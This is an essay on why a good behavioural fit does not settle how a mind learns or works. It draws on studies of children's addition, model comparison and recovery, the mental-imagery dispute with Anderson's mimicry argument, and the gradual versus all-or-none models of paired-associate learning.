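# Why a good fit to behaviour does not settle how a mind learned or works

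## What a good fit to behaviour can and cannot show

Psychologists and neuroscientists mostly study how a mind learns by watching what it does. They record answers, choices or response times, build a model of the process that might have produced them, and measure how closely the model's predictions match the observed responses. This match is called the model's behavioural fit. Different processes can produce the same behaviour, so a model may fit well and still be wrong about the process. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence is compatible with more than one theory.

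### Two children and a hundred sums

Suppose Ada has memorised the hundred single-digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Ben has memorised none of them and instead counts up from the larger number by the smaller, so for 5 + 3 he thinks "6, 7, 8". Both children get everything right on a test of these sums, and a teacher could not tell their answers apart.

Ada and Ben differ outside the test. Ben can do 12 + 7 by counting on from 12. Ada has no stored answer for it, so she is stuck unless someone has taught her about tens. The sum 12 + 7 is a probe test, meaning a new situation in which strategies that gave the same answers during training lead to different responses. Ben also needs longer for 8 + 9 than for 8 + 2, because he has more counting to do. The children's learning trajectories, meaning the sequence from first exposure to final performance, differ too. Ben was reliable early on sums with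 a 1 or a 2 in them and late on 8 + 9, where he has eight chances to lose count, while Ada mastered the sums in whatever order she practised them.

Some children, like Ben, often count up on single-digit sums and do it accurately. *Is counting hindering learning* (2020) set out to identify such children among 166 third- and fourth-graders. Behrens, Kühn and Jäkel (2024), in *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis*, estimated the speed of such counting from the answers of seventh-graders who said they had counted. Each count took about 0.43 seconds, on top of 1.72 seconds for everything else, such as reading the sum and starting to answer. At those speeds, 8 + 2 takes about 2.6 seconds and 8 + 9 about 5.2.

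The example raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the learner does, what strategy the learner uses (the rule that turns what is perceived and remembered into a response), and what learning rule produced that strategy (how experience changed it). Ada, who remembers the sums, and Ben, who counts, can both produce a perfect test paper. Knowing that Ada remembers the sums also does not reveal how she learned them. She may have recited a table, or she may have started by counting, as Ben does. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) uses a computer simulation to explain how children move from counting to remembering. In the simulation, every answer a child states, right or wrong, strengthens the link between the sum and that answer, until one answer is strong enough to retrieve directly. A child who counts accurately keeps strengthening the correct answer and eventually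 no longer needs to count.

A person's errors may show how they learned. Children who work out 8 × 4 by adding fours sometimes add one too few or one too many and get 28 or 36. Siegler noted that children make the same kinds of error later, when they retrieve the answer from memory. A child who had learned the table by recitation would be less likely to make them.

Children can also come to use Ben's strategy in more than one way. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds who did not yet count up from the larger number seven sums a day for about thirty sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered the method for themselves, some within five sessions and others only after the twenty-fifth. Sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, led children to use the method more often. Within two sessions, its share of counting trials rose from 15% to 65%.

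### Equal scores and equal responses

If two children each get 80 out of 100 sums right, that is weak evidence that they are doing the same thing, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to get 80 right and 20 wrong. Their behaviour matches much more closely if they give the same answer to each question, including the same wrong answers. For learners who are partly random, a match this close means having the same probability of each response in each situation, given the same history.

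In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) simulated two learners that learned differently but, with suitable settings, had almost the same learning curve. The task had three pictures and three buttons. One button was correct for the first two pictures, another for the third, and the last was never correct. One learner learned a value for each button under each picture but chose erratically. The other ignored the pictures, learned a single value for each button, and chose consistently. Once the second learner settles on the button that is correct most often, it gets the third picture wrong every time, whereas the first learner makes mistakes on all three pictures. A table of errors by picture would reveal this difference, which a plot of percentage correct does not show.

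Ada and Ben pass even the stronger comparison on the hundred sums. Matching every response is a demanding standard, but it covers only the situations tested and the kinds of response recorded.

### Fitting a model

To compare a model with behaviour response by response, researchers write the model so that it gives a probability to every possible response on every trial. The likelihood, L, is the probability of the whole record under the model. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the responses that actually occurred:

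L = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p_t is the probability of response t, given everything that came before it, and T is the number of responses. The product soon becomes tiny, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, ln L. Most models have free parameters, numbers the theory leaves open, such as an error rate or a counting speed. Fitting the model means searching for the values that make L as large as possible.

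Extra parameters nearly always raise the likelihood, whether or not they correspond to anything in the learner. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice that the person made. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing about any other occasion. The Akaike information criterion, AIC, therefore sets the fit against the number of free parameters, k:

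AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

A lower score is better. Suppose an invented child answers 100 sums. The child gets 45 right out of the 50 in which the smaller number is 4 or less, and 35 right out of the 50 in which it is 5 or more. In one model, Slips, the child knows all the sums and slips equally often on each. Its single parameter is the chance of a right answer, and the best value is 0.8. In a second model, Counting, longer counts go wrong more often. It has a separate chance of a right answer for each set of 50, and the best values are 0.9 and 0.7.

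| Model | Free parameters (k) | ln L | AIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | 1 | −50.0 | 102.1 |
| Counting | 2 | −46.8 | 97.6 |

The record is about 26 times as probable under Counting as under Slips, and Counting still scores better after the penalty for its second parameter. If the child had got 42 and 38 right instead, Counting would still have had the higher likelihood, but Slips would have had the lower, and so better, AIC, at 102.1 against 103.1. The size of the penalty depends on the criterion. AIC adds 2 for each parameter, while the Bayesian information criterion, which Wilson and Collins use, adds ln T, or 4.6 for a hundred responses.

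A high likelihood is partly a sign of a predictable learner. When Wilson and Collins fitted the model that sees the pictures to both of their simulated learners, it gave higher probabilities to the choices of the blind learner than to those of the learner it correctly described, simply because the blind one was less erratic. (Simulating new behaviour from the fitted model exposed the mistake.)

### The best of the models tried

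AIC ranks only the models that someone has proposed. Suppose a colleague now proposes a third, Patchy Memory, in which the child retrieves every answer from memory and has practised the sums with larger numbers less. Like Counting, this model has one chance of success for each half of the test. It arrives at the same values, 0.9 and 0.7, and so has the same likelihood and the same AIC of 97.6. Counting ranked first alone in the earlier comparison only because Patchy Memory was not included.

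Research on children's addition shows that a model can fit solution times well without describing how children solve most sums. For some fifteen years, psychologists widely accepted that first- and second-graders add by counting up from the larger number. The model predicts that solution times rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America found this pattern for both groups and individual children. Siegler found the same pattern in his own averaged data, but he had also asked the children how they solved each sum, and they described five strategies. Most children used at least three, and counting up accounted for only 36% of trials.

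Average answer times can still rise in a straight line with the smaller number when children use a mixture of strategies. Children tend to retrieve the answer, which is quick, when both numbers are small, and to count all the way from one, which is slow, when both are large.

Children's reports are sometimes wrong. A few children in the study with Jenkins said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. The reports are still credible here because they predicted how well the model fit the solution times. On trials where children said they had counted up, the model accounted for 86% of the variance, more than in any earlier study. On trials where they named another strategy, it always accounted for less than 40%.

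A single winning model can also hide differences between people. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, gave 126 people and then another 493 a task in which they could learn from their own rewards or by watching another player. Fitting models to each person separately showed that some people shifted between the two sources as the sources' reliability changed, others kept a fixed mixture, some relied on one source alone, and some did not learn at all. The group averages hid these differences. Where the two sources pointed to different choices, the groups on average followed each about half the time, as they would if everyone mixed the two evenly.

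### Roberts and Pashler's objection

In *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000), Roberts and Pashler criticised the habit of treating a close fit as support for a theory with free parameters. They argued that the fit alone does not show what results the theory could not have fitted, how likely those results were in the first place, or how variable the data are. If the theory could have fitted every plausible result, fitting the observed one does not test it. And if the data are noisy, they may fail to exclude outcomes that the theory forbids. Roberts and Pashler proposed that researchers work out what the theory rules out, check how firmly the data agree with those limits, and ask whether some plausible result would have broken them.

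The model that Behrens and colleagues fitted allows only positive counting times, so a positive estimate tests nothing. The size of the estimate is more informative, because it could have been close to zero. That is roughly what we would expect if the children had been retrieving answers and merely claiming to count. The 95% interval instead runs from 0.38 to 0.49 seconds.

Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory resting mainly on good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. This historical claim is hard to check, and the logical point does not depend on it.

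The main reply is that researchers still need fit to reject models. A model has failed if no setting of its parameters brings it near the data, and researchers can learn this only by fitting it. The case against the old model of children's addition rested largely on how badly the model fit the trials where children said they had done something else. Roberts and Pashler's own procedure also requires agreement between theory and data, so the two sides differ less than the tone of the attack suggests. A good fit supports a model to the extent that a bad fit was a real possibility.

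Even a failed prediction rarely settles whether a theory is wrong. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues describe someone who tests whether coffee makes people alert by having them play a game. The players do worse because coffee makes them jittery, so the theory may be right and the game a bad measure of alertness. Similarly, a counting model that gives every count the same duration could fail to fit a child who counts on every trial but slows down at larger numbers.

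### Identifiability and model recovery

Counting and Patchy Memory fit the right and wrong answers on those sums equally well, however many answers we collect. A model is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would distinguish it from its rivals, so neither model is identifiable from these answers. Parameters can also be unidentifiable. In many models of choice, one parameter sets how consistently the learner picks the better option. Above a certain size, all its values produce nearly the same behaviour, so the data cannot distinguish between them. Identifiability depends on the experiment as much as on the model. Response times, or answers to a few sums like 12 + 7, might well distinguish Counting from Patchy Memory. Such remedies may have limits, since the dispute over mental images in the 1970s produced a proof that one theory can imitate another.

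Researchers can look for the problem before they run an experiment. In model recovery they simulate data from each candidate, fit all the candidates to each simulated data set, and count how often the analysis picks the model that made the data. The result is a confusion matrix. For the three invented models, with 100 sums per child, the success rates given above and a coin toss to settle ties, it looks roughly like this:

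| Model that made the data | Slips chosen | Counting chosen | Patchy Memory chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| Counting | 13% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Patchy Memory | 13% | 43.5% | 43.5% |

A perfect analysis would put 100% in each diagonal cell. With ten times as many sums, the 13% would fall almost to zero, because that confusion comes from a shortage of data. Counting and Patchy Memory would still tie at 50% each.

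Wilson and Collins ran the procedure on five models of people choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines. When the simulated players were fairly erratic, the analysis always identified data from the model that presses buttons at random, but it identified data from the most complex model only 30% of the time. However, when random pressing came out as the best model, the chance that it had produced the data was only 54%, because erratic versions of the other models also look random. When the most complex model came out best, the chance that it had produced the data was 97%. With less erratic players, the models were much easier to tell apart.

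The simulations should therefore use parameter values like those of the real participants. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* used such values to simulate twelve models of how people revise their beliefs, and recovered nearly all of the models.

A sound method can fail such a test. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* points out that a complicated model can generate data that a simple one explains just as well, and a good method will then choose the simple one, even though the complicated one produced the data. Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the matrix contains only the candidate models. Someone who compared counting up from the larger number with counting from one might recover both easily, but would still miss the children who switch between them.

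Researchers still disagree about how people do simple addition. Adults and older children take longer over larger sums, which some attribute to retrieving answers from memory and others to very fast automatic counting. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) defended fast counting against Chen and Campbell, saying that these critics had left out some of the sums that matter. Response times alone seldom settle such questions. Behrens and colleagues note that mathematical psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to tell from response times even whether mental steps run one after another or side by side.

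Some researchers have therefore studied how arithmetic changes as children grow. Andras and Macizo (2025), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, compared 61 first- and sixth-graders. On sums of two equal numbers, such as 3 + 3, first-graders showed the effect of size but sixth-graders did not. On other sums, both grades showed it. They think this pattern fits retrieval better. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and Prado (2023) found that, among some sums, children begin to retrieve the largest ones first. They suggest that counting and retrieval run at the same time, and that counting may be fast enough to finish first on the smallest sums.

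## Mental images: two theories that predict the same responses

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what the mind holds when a person pictures something. Stephen Kosslyn's *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images* asked readers what shape a German shepherd's ears are. Most people report that they call up an image of the dog's head and inspect the ears. Nobody in the dispute denied that people have such experiences. Imagery theorists such as Kosslyn thought the mind works with something laid out in space like a picture, while others, such as Zenon Pylyshyn, thought it works with descriptions, in the same abstract code it uses for the meanings of sentences.

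A picture-like code, such as a grid of dots, represents neighbouring parts of an imagined dog in neighbouring places. A description-like code consists of propositions, which are abstract statements that are true or false, such as that the dog's ears are pointed. A proposition is distinct from the English sentence used to express it, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" would normally count as the same proposition.

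### Turning objects in the mind

Both sides had to explain the results that Shepard and Metzler (1971) reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*. Shepard and Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed a rigid arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, at orientations 0° to 180° apart in steps of 20°. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". A mirror image has all the same parts, so they could not answer by spotting a feature that only one object had.

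The time people took to answer "same" rose linearly with the difference between the angles, from about 1 second when the angles were equal to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. Only 3.2% of their answers were wrong. All eight said they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and could not turn it faster than a certain speed. The average slope of the line corresponds to about 60° per second.

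Half of the "same" pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page. The rest differed by a turn in depth, which changes the whole drawing, as when someone walks around a statue. People were just as fast with these. So they were not simply turning a copy of the flat drawing, because that would have helped only with the pairs that differed by a turn in the plane of the page.

The straight line looked like strong evidence for images. A physical object turning from 0° to 180° must pass through the angles in between, and people seemed to turn objects the same way in thought. The psychologist Fred Attneave wrote in 1974 that he had no idea how anybody could explain such results without a picture-like medium. Kosslyn and his colleague James Pomerantz added that a description should be especially easy to turn by 180°, since one only has to swap left with right and top with bottom, yet people took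 longest at that angle.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, replied that a picture need not be turned gradually either. A computer program that stores a picture as a set of points can turn it by 180° with no more calculation than for 10°. Kosslyn had helped to write a program that turned its images in small steps, but the small steps were an extra assumption about the process. One can just as well assume that the mind updates a description of an object's angle in small steps.

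### How one theory can imitate another

Anderson then gave a general argument. A code produces no behaviour by itself. Something has to turn what a person sees into the code, change the code, and turn the result into a response. Call these processes E for encoding, T for transformation and D for decoding. If the person sees S and gives the response R, then:

R = D(T(E(S)))

We read this from the inside out, so E comes first and D last.

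Now take a rival theory with a different code. Suppose a mapping f turns each code in the original theory into a code in the rival, and never turns two different codes into the same one. An inverse mapping, f⁻¹, then turns the rival's codes back. Suppose also that the rival encodes S as f(E(S)). We can give the rival these processes:

T* = f T f⁻¹ and D* = D f⁻¹

To transform a code, the rival translates it into the original theory's code, applies T and translates the result back. Its response to S is:

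D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D(T(E(S))) = R

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, so the response is the same. This also holds for many transformations in a row, because (f T f⁻¹)ⁿ = f Tⁿ f⁻¹. The two theories therefore match at every stage, just as an accountant using Roman numerals would reach the same totals as a colleague using ordinary ones. This is called mimicry, where one model produces behaviour that was thought to be distinctive of another.

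### An upside-down L

Here is a simpler example than Anderson's own. A person sees either an L or its mirror image, upside down, and has to say which it is. In the picture model, the code is a grid of filled and empty squares. T turns the grid clockwise by a quarter-turn, and D compares the upright figure with a stored L. In the description model, the code is a list of the filled squares. The mapping f reads the list off the grid, and f⁻¹ redraws the grid from the list. Slashes separate the rows of the grid:

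| Stage | Picture model | Description model: filled squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upside down | □■■ / □□■ / □□■ | top middle, top right, middle right, bottom right |
| One quarter-turn | □□□ / □□■ / ■■■ | middle right, bottom right, bottom middle, bottom left |
| Two quarter-turns | ■□□ / ■□□ / ■■□ | bottom middle, bottom left, middle left, top left |

Both models answer "L". At 60° per second, a quarter-turn takes 1.5 seconds, so both can also predict 3 seconds of turning, plus about a second for everything else.

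Under the formula f T f⁻¹, the description model redraws the grid, turns it and reads off a new list. But the model can produce the same list without a grid, by replacing each corner in the list with the next corner clockwise and doing the same for the squares between the corners. "Top right" becomes "bottom right", and "top middle" becomes "middle right".

Anderson found a similar shortcut for the letter R. His description of the letter lists its lines, their lengths and how they join, and gives their angles to an axis separately. To turn the letter, the model changes only those angles, a little at a time. He thought this model was, if anything, more plausible than the picture model it imitated.

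The argument does not show that all codes are equivalent, because f has to preserve every distinction in the original code. Suppose a code recorded only how many squares are filled in each row. An upright L and its mirror image would both be coded as 1, 1, 2, and no later process could tell them apart. People can tell them apart, so a theory with only this code is wrong.

### Extra steps and arbitrary assumptions

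Anderson anticipated the objection that the description model should respond more slowly, because it has to redraw, turn and describe where the picture model only turns. There is often a shortcut, as with the L. Where there is none, we can assume that the description model's operations run faster, so that its three take as long as the picture model's one. Nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

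Suppose people process visual material much faster than verbal material. A theory with a single code for both can predict the same difference, but only by assuming that the mind sometimes works more slowly than it could. Anderson agreed that this assumption would be implausible. He thought such evidence might show whether the mind has one code or several, but not whether any of them is a picture.

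Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He held that the form of a code can make a qualitative difference to performance, and that picture-like codes apparently do differ from others in this way. Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, accepted that one can in principle always adjust the process to suit a different code, but thought this sacrificed too much. A process designed to explain one experiment is ad hoc unless it also explains others. He added that physicists could likewise change what they believe about mass, compensate by changing what they believe about force, and still predict a limited set of results correctly, but they would lose generality.

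Pylyshyn also tested one pairing of code and process: a mental picture and a fixed mechanism that turns the whole picture at once. The speed of such a mechanism should not depend on what the person does with the image afterwards. He asked people to turn a figure in their minds and judge whether a second, smaller figure was part of it. A part that is hard to find should add the same delay at every angle, so response time should still rise with angle at the same rate. Instead, the apparent speed of turning varied with practice, the figure and the part, and it was higher when the part was a natural piece of the figure. This is good evidence against the fixed mechanism, but it does not rule out mental pictures, since people might turn them piece by piece.

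Regular behaviour can also come from what people know or how they understand the task. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn imagines a box that sends English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. A double pulse (i) nearly always comes before a single one (e), except after one particular longer pattern (c). This regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", not from the box's wiring, and would disappear if the box sent French.

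Kosslyn had people memorise a map, picture it and move their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart, which suggested that a mental map has real distances in it. Pylyshyn suspected that they were acting out what it is like to look across a map. His group asked people to imagine a light going off at one place on the map and coming on at another. The time they took no longer depended on the distance, which supported his suspicion.

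### The same answers by the same steps

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent if the mechanisms they describe produce the same outputs from the same inputs. He wanted psychologists to aim for strong equivalence, in which a model also follows the same steps as the mind. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses two computer programs that differ only in their last step, where one adds n and the other adds 2n − n. The programs always produce the same outputs, but they pass through different states.

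Response times can help decide between theories that predict the same responses, if the times reflect how many operations took place. Pylyshyn compares a theory that gets its predicted times from a separate equation with one that derives them from the number of operations. Even if both predict the same times, he expects psychologists to prefer the second, because its predictions follow from its account of the process.

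This demand is less of an answer to Anderson than it seems. Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent if each intermediate state in one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and when one procedure moves between two states, the other moves between their counterparts. Anderson's imitation meets this definition if each use of f T f⁻¹ counts as one step, because f pairs the states of one model with those of the other. The two models of the upside-down L are then strongly equivalent, although one uses a picture and the other a list. The models are not strongly equivalent if redrawing, turning and describing count as three steps. So to apply the definition, we first have to know which operations are basic for the mind, which is part of what Pylyshyn calls its functional architecture. Anderson was content to treat perfectly matched models as the same for most purposes, and he agreed with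 people who felt that the difference between them becomes almost meaningless.

Anderson allowed that the brain might settle the matter, though he thought it unlikely. He wrote that if scientists saw a grid of activity on the brain's surface in the shape of the imagined object, it would be unreasonable to doubt that mental images are picture-like. Brain imaging later produced evidence that points that way. Kosslyn (1994) reports activity in the medial occipital cortex, a visual area at the back of the brain, centred in different places when people imagined large and small objects, as we would expect if imagining uses the map-like layout of the visual cortex. This leaves open what the rest of the brain does with that layout. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, argue more generally that a system's physical workings usually do not determine which function it computes.

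### Imitating a learning rule

A record of learning contains much more than a record of final performance, so it might seem to offer a way out. However, the same construction works for learning. Let w be what the learner has stored, and let e be what happens on a trial. A learning rule L gives the new stored state, L(w, e). A rival learner stores v = f(w) instead and uses this rule:

L*(v, e) = f(L(f⁻¹(v), e))

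In short, L* = f L f⁻¹. If the two stored states match before a trial, they also match after it, so states that match at the start match throughout. The rival still chooses by translating its state back, so it gives each response the same probability as the original theory does on every trial.

Suppose an invented learner, Chance, stores the probability that a lever will pay out. After each reward it moves this number a tenth of the way towards 1. A second learner, Odds, stores the probability of a payout divided by the probability of no payout. After each reward it adds a ninth of one plus the current odds. (A similar pair of rules covers trials without a reward.)

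| Rewards so far | Stored by Chance | Stored by Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 1.47 |

With each reward, the changes get smaller for Chance and larger for Odds, but odds of 1.47 to 1 are the same as a probability of 0.595. If both learners pull the lever with the probability that it will give a reward, no record of their pulls, however long, can distinguish them.

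Learning records can distinguish theories that predict the same final behaviour, as they would for Ada and Ben, but they can't distinguish a theory from an imitation that matches its whole trajectory. To do that, we need to limit the candidate theories. For example, we might consider only learners that change their stored number by a fixed share of the difference between it and the outcome. This would rule out Odds but not Chance. We would need independent evidence for such a limit, perhaps from other tasks or from what is known about the brain.

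### Moore's black boxes

The mathematician Edward Moore had shown in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that such a limit is needed even for simple machines. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states, which an experimenter can study only by giving them inputs and recording their outputs. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another.

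A box has a button and a lamp. The lamp is dark at the start and stays dark for a thousand presses. The box may be empty, or it may contain a counter that lights the lamp at press 1,001. But if we know that the box has at most ten internal states, nine presses are enough to show that the lamp will never light, because by then the box has either been in all its states or begun to repeat itself. Moore proved a general result of this kind. If we know an upper limit on a machine's number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can identify it, apart from internal differences that never affect its outputs.

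People who are learning do not meet the second requirement. A child who has learned 8 + 9 cannot unlearn it so that researchers can repeat the experiment. Researchers can test another child, but that child is not a copy of the first.

### Evidence so far and all possible evidence

If the lamp has stayed dark for a thousand presses, we can't yet tell whether the box is empty or contains the counter, but one more press will show which. Philosophers call this transient underdetermination. No number of presses can distinguish the empty box from one with a hidden switch that flips at every press but never affects the lamp. If presses and lamps are all the evidence we can ever have, that underdetermination is permanent.

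Behaviour can never distinguish Anderson's imitations from the theories they imitate, but we might be able to examine the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that what counts as possible evidence changes as instruments and background knowledge improve. Two theories that seem to agree on everything may therefore disagree about something that nobody can observe yet.

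Working scientists mostly face transient underdetermination. Pylyshyn, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, points out that theories people call equivalent usually agree on only part of the evidence. Counting and Patchy Memory, for example, may agree only on which answers will be right or wrong. A perfect imitation of a theory is usually one that a critic has built from it, and it shares any false predictions the original makes.

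When two theories predict all the same responses, researchers cannot infer the form of a mental code from responses alone, as many tried to do in the imagery dispute. Anderson leaned towards setting aside the question of form and trying to build one model, pictorial or propositional, that fits all the results. He wrote in 1978 that no explicit model of either kind came close to doing so.

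## Word-pair learning: gradual and sudden learning with the same average curve

Rival theories of learning usually differ more in their predictions than Chance and Odds, the two invented learners we can't tell apart from any record of their choices. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists disagreed about whether people form a new association gradually or all at once. The simplest versions of the two views predict the same average learning curve, but different patterns in the order of a person's right and wrong answers.

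Much of the evidence came from paired-associate learning, in which people learn which response goes with which item. For example, a person sees the letters QX, answers "1" or "2", and then finds out which was right. A trial is one run through the whole list of items, which the experimenter shuffles before each trial. People know all N possible answers in advance and have to give one for each item. If each answer is correct for equally many items, a guess is right with probability 1/N.

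### Two models and one curve

In the gradual model, which psychologists call the linear model, the probability of an error on an item starts at 1 − 1/N, because the person can only guess. Each time the person sees the correct answer, this probability falls by a fixed proportion, c. So every trial multiplies it by 1 − c, and by trial n this has happened n − 1 times:

P(error on trial n) = (1 − 1/N)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

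In the all-or-none model, the person guesses until they learn the item, and after that they always get it right. Each time they see the correct answer, they have the same chance, c, of learning it. They make an error on trial n only if they failed to learn the item on all n − 1 earlier trials, which has probability (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹, and then guess wrong, which has probability 1 − 1/N. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same formula.

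Calfee, Atkinson and Shelton (1964), in *Mathematical Models for Verbal Learning*, compare the gradual model to a knob that someone turns a little less each time, and the all-or-none model to a switch. They drew the curve that both models predict, with c = 0.42, through data from students who had learned to match 18 Greek letters with three nonsense syllables. The curve ran very close to the data, but since both models predict it, the fit gives no reason to prefer either.

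Suppose there are two possible answers and c is 0.25. Both models predict errors on 50% of items on trial 1, 37.5% on trial 2 and 15.8% on trial 5. In the gradual model, every item has a 15.8% chance of an error on trial 5. In the all-or-none model, the person has already learned about 68% of the items and guesses on the other 32%, getting half of those wrong.

### What the average leaves out

If a person gets an item wrong on trial 4, the two models give different chances of an error on trial 5. In the gradual model, the chance is still 15.8%, because the item has had as much practice as any other. In the all-or-none model, the error means that the person had not learned the item before trial 4. To get it wrong again, they must fail to learn it on trial 4 and then guess wrong on trial 5, so the chance is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%.

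The models also differ in how they spread errors over items. The mean number of errors per item, m, is (1 − 1/N)/c in both models, which here is 2. In the gradual model, an error on one trial does not affect the chance of an error on another, so the variance is the sum of the variances of the separate trials, about 1.43. In the all-or-none model, the variance is m + (1 − 2c)m², or 4. It is larger because the person learns some items early and keeps guessing at others for a long time.

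| Prediction when N = 2 and c = 0.25 | Gradual | All-or-none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on trial 5 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Errors on trial 5 after an error on trial 4 | 15.8% | 37.5% |
| Errors on trial 5 after a correct answer on trial 4 | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Mean number of errors per item | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of the number of errors per item | 1.43 | 4 |
| Items that the person never gets wrong | 9% | 20% |

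*Learning and the Structure of Information* (Jamison, Lhamon and Suppes, 1970) describes a family of models that all have this average curve. On each trial, the learner's probability of being right jumps to a random point between its present value and 1, covering a proportion c of the distance on average. The gradual model is the case where every jump is exactly average size, and the all-or-none model is the case where every jump covers either the whole distance or none of it. There are infinitely many models in between.

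### Bower's experiment

*Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning* (Bower, 1961) tested the two models on 29 people. Each person learned ten pairs of consonants, five matched with the number 1 and five with the number 2, until they went through the list twice in a row without an error. They made an average of 1.45 errors per item. Setting (1 − 1/N)/c equal to 1.45 gives a c of about 0.344. Neither model had any other free parameter, so c fixed all the remaining predictions.

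| Average per item | Gradual | Observed | All-or-none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the number of errors | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| Trial of the last error | 3.08 | 2.33 | 2.18 |
| Switches between right and wrong answers | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Runs of four errors | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Chance of a correct answer after an error | 73.0% | 66.6% | 67.2% |

The all-or-none model came closer than the gradual model on 17 of the 19 measures for which Bower had predictions from both. It predicted that people would make no further errors on 63.8% of items after their first correct answer, and the observed figure was 62.8%. In an overall test of how well three answers in a row predicted the next one, the misfit was 9.4 for the all-or-none model and 98.4 for the gradual model. A misfit above about 14 would count against a model at the usual 5% level. These results are much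 stronger evidence for the all-or-none model than its fit to the average curve, because the gradual model, which has the same single parameter, failed these tests.

Bower tested another consequence of the all-or-none model. In that model, a person who gets an item wrong on trial 6 has not learned it yet, so they should make as many further errors as someone who gets it wrong on trial 1. In the gradual model, the person on trial 6 should make fewer, because they have had more practice. Bower pooled these data with data from 47 other people and found that the number of further errors was nearly the same whichever trial, from 1 to 6, the error came on.

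The pooling makes this result harder to interpret, because some of the added people had three or eight possible answers instead of two. If some items are harder to learn, they make up a growing share of the items people still get wrong on later trials, which raises the number of further errors. This could hide a modest benefit from practice.

### Performance before the last error

Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, proposed a more direct test. Until the last error on an item, the person can't have learned it, so if the all-or-none model is right, they are guessing on all those trials and should show no improvement. The analysis has to leave out the last error itself, since by definition it is always wrong. In the example with two answers and c = 0.25, take the items on which the last error came on trial 5:

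| Correct answers on | Gradual | All-or-none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Trial 2 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Trial 3 | 71.9% | 50% |
| Trial 4 | 78.9% | 50% |

This test leaves out the long strings of correct answers that follow learning, which can make a model look better than it is. It also allows some people to learn faster than others, whereas many of Bower's predictions assume the same c for everyone.

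Suppes and Ginsberg applied the test to seven experiments on children learning concepts, adults learning pairs or choosing between two keys, and rats in a T-shaped maze. At first they averaged the answers by trial number, and none of their 16 tests showed a significant change before the last error. In Bower's data, accuracy on items people had not yet learned stayed close to 50% for seven trials, while accuracy on all items rose to 96%.

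However, many of the curves crept upwards slightly, and Suppes and Ginsberg realised that their method could hide a real improvement. If learners improve just before their last error, the fast ones do so on early trials, where they raise an average that should be low. To avoid this, Suppes and Ginsberg divided each learner's answers before the last error into four equal parts, and then averaged the first quarters together, the second quarters together, and so on. (Psychologists call the result a Vincent curve.)

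This time, six of the ten curves rose significantly. Adults choosing between two keys, only one of which ever paid out, picked that key 45% of the time in the first two quarters, 54% in the third and 79% in the last. The curves for three of the five shapes that kindergarten children learned to recognise stayed roughly flat. Suppes and Ginsberg did not have Bower's raw data for this second test, so we do not know whether his learners would have passed it.

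The results do not support the gradual model either. The rising curves mostly stayed flat for the first two or three quarters and then climbed. The simplest gradual model can't produce that shape. Suppes and Ginsberg estimated that the all-or-none model accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the data. They suggested that each item might have two parts and that people learn each part all at once, so accuracy rises in two steps.

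### More than two possible answers

*A Comparison of Paired-Associate Learning Models Having Different Acquisition and Retention Axioms* (Atkinson and Crothers, 1964) tested seven models on eight data sets. The learners ranged from four-year-olds to college students, and they had three or four possible answers instead of two. For each item, Atkinson and Crothers recorded which of trials 2 to 5 the learner got right, which gives 16 possible patterns. They then compared how often each pattern occurred with how often each model predicted it would.

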